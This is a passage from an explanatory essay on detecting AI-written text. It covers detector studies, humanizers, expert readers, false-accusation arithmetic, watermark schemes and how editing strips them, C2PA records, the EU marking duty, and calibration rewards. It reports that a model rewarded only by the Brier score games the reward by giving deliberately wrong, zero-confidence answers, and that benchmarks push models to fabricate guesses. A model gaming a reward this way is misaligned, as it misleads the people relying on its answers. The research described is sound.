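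The economists also tested how well the detectors would work for an institution that tolerated a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. They adjusted each detector's threshold to meet that cap and counted the AI text it missed. Pangram missed less than 0.4% of the text from any of the four chatbots, Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%, RoBERTa missed nearly everything, and GPTZero missed everything. GPTZero evidently gave about 14 of the human passages its highest score, and the cap allowed only about 10 false alarms, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed less than 3%.

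Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each abstract: one polished without the article, one polished with the full article for context, and one written from the article alone. They scored everything with the detectors Pangram and GPTZero, then ran it through a humanizer called Undetectable AI and scored it again.

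Epoch AI tested a way to avoid detection without a humanizer. It had three recent models write passages of about 500 words, either from a short, basic prompt or when given five passages by an author whose style they were to imitate.

The table gives the share of machine text that each detector missed. The ranges for Jabarian and Imas cover different genres and chatbots, and those for Karr and colleagues cover the two periods.

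| Machine text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: plain | 0–2% | 0–7% | 0–4% |
| Jabarian and Imas: after StealthGPT | 0–5% | 26–77% | 2–21% |
| Karr and colleagues: new abstract | 3% | 15–16% | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues: polished abstract | 20–36% | 52–62% | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues: all versions after Undetectable AI | over 96% | 96% | not tested |
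| Epoch AI: basic prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Epoch AI: imitation of an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |

The studies mostly agree about undisguised text that a chatbot wrote from scratch, especially in their results for Pangram. They also agree about older human writing. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015.

The studies conflict mainly over humanizers. Pangram caught at least 95% of StealthGPT's rewrites in the earlier study, but less than 4% of Undetectable AI's in Karr and colleagues' test. The texts also differed, but the abstracts' length does not fully explain the gap, because Pangram did well on humanized reviews that were even shorter. Scientific prose may have contributed, since it was the hardest genre in Epoch AI's test, where Pangram missed 25% of the scientific imitations overall and 48% of Gemini's. But even 48% is only half the miss rate in Karr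 and colleagues' test, so the humanizer itself probably made most of the difference. Their version of Undetectable AI was about a year newer than the StealthGPT in the earlier study. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense, so some of the humanizer's success may have come from damaging the content.

The other dispute concerns authors who use a chatbot only to improve their own writing. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from the earlier period and 80% from the later one, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest AI editing carries a higher risk of punishment than using a humanizer to cheat. Their figures support this for authors who hand a chatbot the whole abstract, but not for those who only have it correct their grammar, because the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human,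 without limiting the changes. Jabarian and Imas's main test included no AI-edited writing, since every passage was entirely human or entirely machine-written.

Among the unmodified abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. Nobody knows how many of these authors had used a chatbot. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, which suggests that detectors misclassify the style of some fields as machine-written. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015, so the field's traditional style can't fully explain its higher rate now. Either theologians now use chatbots more than chemists do, or their own writing has changed.

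Karr and colleagues also report that the two detectors agreed less after humanizing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. But each detector cleared about 96% or more of the humanized machine text, so the two must have given the same verdict on more than nine-tenths of it. They disagreed about which of the few remaining texts to flag.

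### Readers who know the habits

Some people detect machine-written text as well as the best software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read articles of under 1,000 words, half from American publications and half written by a chatbot given the same headlines. Four readers who never used chatbots for writing did about as well as chance, although they were confident in their answers. Five who often used them did far better, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

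The 300 articles came in five rounds, each with 30 machine-written articles. The table shows the share of these that the five expert readers and three detectors caught.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% |
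| Binoculars | 100% | 93% | 60% | 73% | 7% |

For the last round, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to write down the clues they used, then gave the list to OpenAI's o1-pro with instructions to avoid them. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 42% of their correct explanations, down from 57%, but they found enough other clues to recognize the text. For instance, real people's names appeared more often in the humanized articles, but with titles such as "Dr." much more often than in journalists' writing.

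Across all the explanations, 53% mentioned vocabulary, 36% sentence structure, 25% grammar and punctuation, 24% originality, 22% quotations and 20% clarity. Experts noticed lists of exactly three items, conclusions full of vague optimism, and that human journalists repeat "says" while chatbots use alternatives such as "notes". Grammar misled the non-experts, who expected people to make fewer mistakes than a machine, when in fact people made more.

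Fake-sounding quotations may be a sign both that a machine wrote an article and that the article is unreliable. One expert wrote that the quotes in a GPT-4o article felt fake because every source spoke in the same style as the article. The quotes were probably invented, since a chatbot that has only a headline has nobody to quote. But Russell and colleagues did not check the facts in the articles, and the experts seldom relied on factual errors.

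Individual experts were much less reliable than the vote. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, so caught 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude round. The vote worked because the five experts looked for different things. This supports the earlier argument that a model can easily lose any one habit but not many at once.

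Five readers are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues chose them partly for their skill. Four were recruited because their backgrounds resembled that of a reader who had already done extremely well. The readers also knew the habits of 2024 models, and many of those habits have since changed. Each reader cost $2 per article, so a vote of all five cost $10, whereas Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's price at about two cents per passage.

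### How many of the accused are innocent?

A teacher who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that the student is innocent. A detector's false positive rate doesn't answer this, because the answer also depends on how many students cheat and how many of them the detector catches. If p is the share of essays that a machine wrote, f the false positive rate and r the recall, then

share of flagged essays that are innocent = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pr]

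Suppose that 1,000 students each submit an essay. The table uses false positive rates of 0.5%, the cap from Jabarian and Imas' study, and 4%, which Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai. The detector catches 97% of plain machine text and 4% of humanized text, close to Pangram's results in Karr and colleagues' study. The numbers of students who cheat are invented.

| | Innocent share of flags, at a 0.5% false positive rate | At 4% |
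|---|---|---|
| 100 machine-written essays, undisguised | 4% | 27% |
| 20 machine-written essays, undisguised | 20% | 67% |
| 100 machine-written essays, all humanized | 53% | 90% |
| 100 machine-written essays, undisguised; 300 honest students polish theirs with a permitted chatbot | 67% | 69% |

In the third row, the detector wrongly flags no more people than in the first, but each flag is less trustworthy because the detector misses most of the guilty students. A school that sees humanizers spread should therefore put less weight on each flag, even if the vendor's false positive rate is accurate.

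The fourth row assumes that the detector flags 64% of the polished essays, as Pangram did with the older abstracts. It would then flag 192 students for permitted help, twice as many as it catches cheating. A lower false positive rate would hardly change this, because a model did change the wording of these essays. The school would be wrong to treat that as proof of misconduct.

The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of essays a student submits. A student who submits 40 essays, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, has an 18% chance of at least one. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. Most students will have a lower risk, and a few whose style resembles a chatbot's will have a much higher one.

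Buyers can't easily verify such low rates. In a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognized human writing, while some other detectors wrongly flagged every text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. But in Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai flagged 10% of passages from published fiction that predates ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human passages would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of that size.

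Karr and colleagues recommend that schools treat a detector's flag as weak evidence and also look at drafts, revision histories and the student's own account of the work. Constantin describes "autotypers", programs that fake a revision history by entering a finished essay into a document over several hours, with typos and deletions. A student's explanation is harder to fake, because the student has to understand the work.

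### Who moves last

Once a company releases a detector, anyone can test a text against it, change the text and test it again. The company usually can't respond until it has collected examples of the new trick and retrained the detector. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) argue that this order of moves is a basic weakness of existing detectors. Hardt and colleagues' game has the same order, but its Jury could raise the threshold for passing because gaming it took effort. Rewriting a text takes so little effort that a higher threshold would mostly catch honest writers.

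Ren and colleagues found that Pangram caught 96% of ordinary machine-written scientific abstracts but 27% of those rewritten specifically to evade it, although the rewrites generally preserved the content. Training a model against a detector's score can also lower that score, as researchers had shown by 2024. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) confirmed this in *Residuals of Humanity*, using a shared task in September 2026, where the resulting text was shorter, simpler and less varied. Their model did less well against detectors it had not trained on, so a detector that stays private keeps some of its advantage.

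Detectors can fall behind even when nobody is trying to evade them. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Ren and colleagues found that the detector Pangram classed only 34% of the model's output as written or assisted by AI, though Pangram was nearly perfect on older models.

Human and machine text can still differ when a detector fails to separate them. When Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of the disguised text, it could tell that text from human writing almost perfectly, often from a single sentence. The disguised text still had tells, but not ones the fixed detector could pick up. This is consistent with the case that tells persist, but someone who has only last year's detector may still miss them.

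Ren and colleagues propose adjusting the detector to the texts it is checking. Their method takes writing known to be human and a batch of unlabelled new texts, then looks for a rule that classes all the known human writing as human and as little of the new batch as possible. If many texts in the batch come from the same chatbot or humanizer, the features they share make them stand out as a group. The method caught 93% of the rewritten abstracts that mostly got past Pangram. Because it needs a batch of texts, it suits a journal with thousands of submissions better than a teacher with one suspicious essay.

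The method still needs reliable samples of current human writing, and these are becoming scarce. Old samples are free of machine-written text but go out of date. When Ren and colleagues trained a standard word-based estimator on abstracts from 2010, it estimated that 15% of sentences in abstracts from 2020 were machine-written, when the true figure was close to zero. Human style has probably changed faster since then, because people now pick up words from chatbots, as Yakura and colleagues found in unscripted speech.

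New samples of human writing may contain machine text, as Fırat Mıhcı, founder of a humanizer company, warned. A web search turned up no published version of Mıhcı's study, and the word counts reported in TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* don't show that any detector has learned from such text. Ren and colleagues also point out that nobody can guarantee that text from after 2022 is human, and that paying people to write under supervision is expensive.

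Even modest contamination could make a detector much worse. Suppose a company checks its detector on 1,000 recent texts that it believes to be human, but a machine wrote 100 of them. A perfect detector would flag those 100 and appear to have a false positive rate of 10%. To lower the apparent rate to 0.5%, the company would have to adjust the detector to flag at most 5 of the 1,000 texts. The detector would then miss at least 95 of the 100 machine-written texts, but the company would see only a lower false positive rate.

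## Do deliberately planted signs fare better? Watermarks and signed records

A watermark detector looks for a pattern that a developer added on purpose. It can calculate the chance that unmarked text will match the pattern by luck, so it needs no samples of human writing. Old or contaminated samples, which can ruin an ordinary detector, therefore have little effect on it.

The pattern depends on a secret key. A language model often has several acceptable candidates for the next token, and ordinary software picks one with a random number. Watermarking software uses the key and the preceding words to choose. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but anyone who knows pi can recognize the sequence.

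An author can see and delete "delve", but without the key, nobody can see which words carry a watermark, and a scorer can't penalize a model for using them. People don't pick up the pattern from chatbots either. Goedecke points out that a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark. In signalling theory, the mark is an index, like a password.

Training that removes em dashes leaves these watermarks in place, because the developer's software adds the watermark as it picks each token. The main threat to a watermark is people editing or rewriting the text.

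### Counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme simple enough to work through by hand. Before the model writes each token, the software seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the probability of each green token relative to any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 if δ is 2.

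The boost has a large effect only when several next tokens are plausible. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 50%, the boost raises it to 88%. But if a red token had a probability of 99%, the model still picks it 93% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens altogether, but it could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

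The detector rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens, without needing the model. It then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text has γT green tokens on average. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that average.

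Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and γ is 0.5. Without a watermark, it should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If it has 130, z is 4.2, which is above the threshold of 4 set by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, so the detector flags the passage. Unmarked text exceeds that threshold about 3 times in 100,000. If someone then rewrites the passage and 110 green tokens remain, z falls to 1.4. About 8% of unmarked passages score at least that high, so the result is no longer good evidence of a watermark.

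In an experiment with OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, watermarked passages of about 200 tokens had 159.5 green tokens on average, for a z-score of 8.4. The detector caught 98.4% of them. It mostly missed passages where the model had little choice of words, such as text it had memorized. Repetition can cause false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name gains a green token each time, unless the detector counts each pair of words only once.

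### SynthID-Text and the Gemini test

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a small tournament. The key and the four preceding tokens determine several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. In each pair of candidates, the one with the higher score under the first function advances, and ties are broken at random. The second function decides the next round and the third decides the final, whose winner goes into the text. The detector averages the scores of all the tokens in a passage. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

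If a model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey", two draws give different words half the time. When they differ, the winner of the first round has a 3/4 chance of scoring 1, rather than 1/2. The average score under the first function is therefore 0.625. If the model gives one word a 99% probability, two draws differ only about 2% of the time and the average is 0.505, which is almost no signal.

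With two candidates in each match, every word keeps its original probability on average across the random seeds, whereas green lists distort the model's choices a little. Google added the watermark to some of Gemini's answers to test whether users noticed any loss of quality. Across nearly 20 million responses, users' ratings showed no significant difference. The design company ZURB puts the gap in the rate of thumbs-up ratings at 0.01 percent. The test is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't bother readers, but it did not measure whether the watermark survived users' changes to the text. Google has since used SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude.

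Training can weaken a watermark without targeting it. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to have fewer likely options for the next word, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can narrow those options further. Both leave less variation in word choice to carry the watermark.

### What editing does to the mark

Changing a word damages these watermarks in two ways. The word itself no longer carries the signal, and the words after it lose the seed that explained them. If the seed depends on the previous h tokens, a token still counts only if it and all h tokens before it survive. When edits fall at random on a share f of the tokens, the share of the signal that remains is

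(1 − f)^(h + 1)

The table applies this to a green-list passage that starts with a z of 8.4, as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment.

| Tokens changed | Signal left if h = 1 | z | Signal left if h = 4 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 7.6 | 77% | 6.5 |
| 15% | 72% | 6.1 | 44% | 3.7 |
| 25% | 56% | 4.7 | 24% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 25% | 2.1 | 3% | 0.3 |

A developer might still choose a larger h to protect the secret. With h = 1, an outsider who can query the detector freely could work out some of the lists. For a vocabulary of 50,000, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula gives 2.5 billion tokens of queries to recover every list if h is 1, and about 3 × 10^23 if h is 4. So a pattern that is harder to discover is also easier to destroy by accident. *VOW* (2026) found the same trade-off in a different watermark, which kept more of its signal after editing when h was 1 than when h was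 4.

A watermark detector can have a high AUROC on lightly edited text and still miss most of it. *ByteMark* (2026) deleted 15% of the words from marked passages, or inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of the length. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 for both SynthID-Text and green lists, but the paper warns that recall can still be low at a threshold chosen for unedited text. Suppose unmarked passages have an average z of 0 and edited marked passages an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.98, but 16% of the edited passages exceed a threshold of 4.

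OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on October 5, 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's own figures. The detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, at a false positive rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of words. After a quarter of the words were changed, the detection rate fell to 17%.

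Paraphrasing and translation damage watermarks more than swapping a few words does. *VOW* found that no watermark it tested stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing, including paraphrasing by GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. Replacing words with synonyms did much less harm. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the SynthID-Text mark from 58 of the 59 passages in which the detector had found it. The same paper reports another group's 2025 tests of SynthID-Text, in which the detector identified 50% of watermarked texts after one kind of paraphrase and 23% after translation.

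The figure of 58 out of 59 probably overstates how fragile the watermark is. The detector had found the mark in only 20% of the untouched passages, far less than in other tests, so the passages may have been too short or the settings poor. It also flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts, including a standard typing-test sentence. A fixed threshold could explain such false positives. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) used an open-source toolkit's default threshold of 0.52. If a detector averages 30 scores for each token, an unmarked 10-token sentence has about a 24% chance of exceeding 0.52 by luck, while an unmarked 400-token passage has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance. According to the same paper, outsiders test the public code instead of Google's own detector because Gemini gives only a yes or no, with no score.

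Another approach ties the pattern to the text's meaning instead of its exact words, since meaning should survive translation. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) compared several watermarks of this kind, and its own method did best after translation into German and French. After paraphrasing, the ranking at a 1% false positive rate depended on whether the researchers set the threshold using human text or unmarked machine text. A developer would therefore need to know which kind of unmarked text the detector will process before choosing a watermark.

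### The argument that no watermark can be strong

Better engineering may not solve the problem. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text much worse. They argue that strong watermarks are impossible:

- A person who wants to remove the mark can tell whether an altered answer is as good as the original.
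- Small changes often preserve quality, and enough of them can lead from one good answer to almost any other.
- Only a small share of all possible good answers carry the mark, since otherwise the detector would often flag unmarked text.
- Therefore, that person can reach an equally good answer without the mark, even without the key or any knowledge of the scheme.

The new answer can differ in meaning from the original. A student removing the mark from an essay, for example, needs only another essay that would get the same grade. The argument therefore applies even to watermarks based on meaning. The facts can also change, as they did when StealthGPT added an invented recommendation to a chatbot's text.

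Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on three watermarks in text from Llama 2 7B. Rewriting the text lowered the average z-scores from 3.5–8.2 to 0.7–1.6. GPT-4, which was not used in the rewriting, rated the originals only slightly better, with average scores of −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. These scores cover only texts from which the watermark was removed, so they don't reflect any loss of quality in failed attempts.

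Some researchers reply that the premises are hard to satisfy. Raschka notes that someone who doesn't know where the mark is has to change many words, which may make the text worse. Kirchenbauer and colleagues add that someone with an equally good unmarked model would have no reason to use the marked one. These replies were stronger in 2023, when Zhang and colleagues observed that paraphrasing had mixed success because it often left phrases of the original intact. *VOW*'s results suggest that a current model can often remove a mark in a single rewrite, which takes much less work than the general method in the proof.

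A better reply is that most people won't try to remove a watermark. Zhang and colleagues say that weak watermarks, which survive only certain changes, can still help keep machine text out of training data and make cheating less convenient. A commenter on the forum post *Is text watermarking a lost cause*, who had once studied audio watermarks, called watermarks a lost cause analytically but "viable socially and legally for quite some time".

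Suppose people paste 900 of 1,000 marked texts without changes and rewrite the other 100. A detector that catches 95% of the untouched texts and none of the rewritten ones has 86% recall overall. That would be good enough to estimate how much of a website a chatbot wrote. It would be less useful to a school, because the students most determined to cheat are the most likely to rewrite.

### Missing and misleading marks

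Finding no watermark does little to show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short, or its facts may have left the model little choice of words. Code usually carries a weaker watermark than prose for the same reason. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can leave out the watermarking step. Different companies also use different keys, so a test for Claude's watermark cannot detect text from Gemini. Running ten companies' detectors, each with an independent false positive rate of 1%, would falsely flag about 10% of human texts.

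A detected mark doesn't prove that the model was the author either. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that people also use Claude to translate, summarize and proofread. A translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading alone may trigger detection, while Anthropic says that corrections to grammar and punctuation may be too few to register. Both can be right, since the result depends on how much Claude changes.

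An outsider who learns enough of a watermark's pattern could also forge it in new text. Even someone who doesn't know the pattern could add a false sentence to text that already carries the watermark. A mark that survives light editing would survive this change too, so the false sentence would appear to come from Claude.

Companies can reduce the risk of forgery and removal by limiting who can use the detector. OpenAI offers its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations. Anthropic's is in private preview for some businesses and for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organizations. These limits protect the secret, but they also prevent most readers from checking a text themselves.

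### Signed records and how they get lost

A signed record is a note about where a file came from, attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. The software that makes or edits a file writes the note and signs it with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the note and whether the note or the file has changed since.

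Unlike a watermark, a signature does not depend on a statistical threshold. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in 2024 that signed records would eliminate false positives. Someone without the private key can't produce a valid signature, so forging a record is much harder than imitating a writing habit.

But a signed record is easy to remove. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its record. Text loses its record even more easily, because copying a paragraph out of a document leaves the record behind. Anthropic therefore attaches C2PA records to files such as images but relies on the watermark for text.

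Using a watermark and a signed record together can make up for some of their weaknesses. On May 19, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add Google's SynthID watermark to its images, alongside the C2PA records it already used. The record can hold more detail, while the watermark may survive a screenshot. Google confirms that it works with OpenAI on SynthID in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026). OpenAI extended SynthID to audio in July but uses textGrain for text.

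If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither a record nor a watermark in an image, that result doesn't rule out OpenAI as the source. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many image generators have little incentive to take part. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but unsigned files will remain ordinary as long as so much software produces them.

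### The European marking duty

OpenAI had a text watermark by 2024 but did not release it. The company said people could easily get around it by translating the text or having another model rewrite it (The Decoder, 2024). OpenAI also worried that it would be unfair to people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. Its new watermark has similar weaknesses, but the law has changed.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, postponed some other parts but left this date in place, according to the law firm Cobalt. Systems already on the market had until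 December 2, 2026, to comply, according to the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic says has about 190 signatories, sets out how companies can comply. Companies have applied the rules differently. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. In October, OpenAI said that eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU would carry a watermark within weeks. Elsewhere, the watermark is off by default, but OpenAI's API customers can switch it on for some models.

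The duty to add a mark that software can detect is separate from any duty to tell readers that AI generated the text. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a publisher generally has to disclose AI-generated text only if it informs the public about certain matters of public interest. Even then, the publisher doesn't have to disclose it if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that an article written entirely by AI can therefore appear without a label, while Claude may mark an email it only proofread, even though the Act exempts proofreading.

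### Origin is not truth

Like a tell of machine authorship, a watermark or signed record is evidence of where a text came from, not of whether it is true. A signature can identify the company that issued a document, which gives readers someone to hold responsible, but a company can also sign a false document.

Factual details are also among the hardest places to find a watermark. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Once Claude has written "Principia", only one next word is right, so the watermark can't affect the choice. When a model invents a date, it may have many likely candidates, so the watermark could in theory be stronger in invented details than in correct ones. But a single detail is too short to test. Even if all five tokens of an invented date were green, z would be only 2.2, and one in 32 unmarked five-token phrases would score as high by chance. A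 wrong date can also be the only likely candidate, which leaves the watermark as little room as a correct date does.

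## Which signals of reliability could last?

A lasting signal of reliability has to stay tied to accuracy even when developers reward models for producing it. A watermark can survive training and still give no evidence about whether a date in the text is right. The test for each candidate is whether rewarding it makes a model more accurate, makes it admit more of its errors, or only teaches it to produce the signal.

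### Grading a stated confidence

Hedges do badly on this test, because a model can drop "probably" from a wrong answer as easily as from a right one. A percentage is just as easy to write, but a developer who knows the right answers can grade it. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, penalizes a stated confidence q by (1 − q)² if the answer is right and by q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

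p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right therefore does best by stating 70%, which gives an average penalty of 0.21. The average penalty rises to 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest report gives the best average score. The Brier score is proper because it squares the gap between the stated probability q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a model that is right 70% of the time would get an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so exaggerating would improve its score.

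If a proper score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Under the Brier score, a model that honestly states its probability p of being right has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.7 but zero when p is zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with the Brier score alone. It answered 0.03% of the easier problems in a maths dataset correctly, compared with 95% when they rewarded only right answers.

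The remedy is to add a point for a right answer. A model that is right with probability p, and honestly reports p as its confidence, then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) proves this for the Brier score and extends it to other proper scoring rules with bounded penalties.

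The two parts of the reward have to be balanced. When Tan and colleagues doubled the Brier penalty, honest answers scored 2p² − p on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below one-half, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores higher than an honest attempt. In a reading test where the researchers had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With the balanced reward, it was 63% and 20%.

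However, good incentives don't guarantee good results. Another of Tan and colleagues' rewards also favours honesty and effort in theory, but punishes extreme overconfidence much more harshly. Training with it cut accuracy on the easier problems in a second maths dataset from 53% to 33%.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model then has nothing to lose by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason why fabrication persists after training. They propose telling the model, as part of the question, that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. The average score for answering is then

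p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, an error costs 1, 3 and 9 points. A model that is 70% likely to be right gains 0.4 points on average by answering at the lowest threshold. At the other two it loses 0.2 and 2 points, so it should say that it doesn't know.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

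Telling a model the scoring rule makes the test fair, but ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore keeps the rule hidden when it grades products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points per error, which is equivalent to an 80% confidence threshold for answering. Hiding the rule tests how readily a product declines to answer by default, while stating it tests whether a model can adjust when told the stakes.

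A developer can also use the rule as a reward. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a random threshold with every training question. The trained model's refusals barely depended on the threshold, and it often refused even when errors carried no penalty.

They had more success when they asked the model to state a confidence q and calculated its average score over every threshold t, assuming it answered only when q was above t. After they rescaled the points, the average came to 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score, the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. Rewarding a model for honest percentages in this way is therefore equivalent to testing it with every possible penalty for an error.

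### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Both groups compared this reward with the usual one, which pays only for right answers. The table gives the calibration error. (Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of the measure.)

| Training and test | Before training | Reward for right answers only | Reward for right answers and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: trained and tested on reading questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
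| Same models, unfamiliar questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues: trained and tested on maths | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Same models, unfamiliar questions | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Wu and colleagues: trained on maths, tested on a maths competition | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Same models, SimpleQA | 0.82 | not reported | 0.46 |

On familiar kinds of question, the calibration reward worked very well and barely reduced accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' reading test, the model answered 62.1% of questions correctly with the reward and 63.0% without it. Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than the prompt, since asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

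Low calibration error alone does not make a stated confidence useful. A model that is right 62% of the time could say "62%" after every answer and have no calibration error, but readers could not tell which answers to check. The Brier score also rewards a model for giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 34% chance on the rest. Under the combined reward, it averages 0.46 points per question if it states those figures and 0.38 if it states 62% every time.

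Damani and colleagues' calibrated model had an AUROC of 0.69 for separating right answers from wrong ones on the reading questions, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary model. On unfamiliar questions, its AUROC was 0.68, so its percentages ranked answers about as well as on the reading questions, but they were off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

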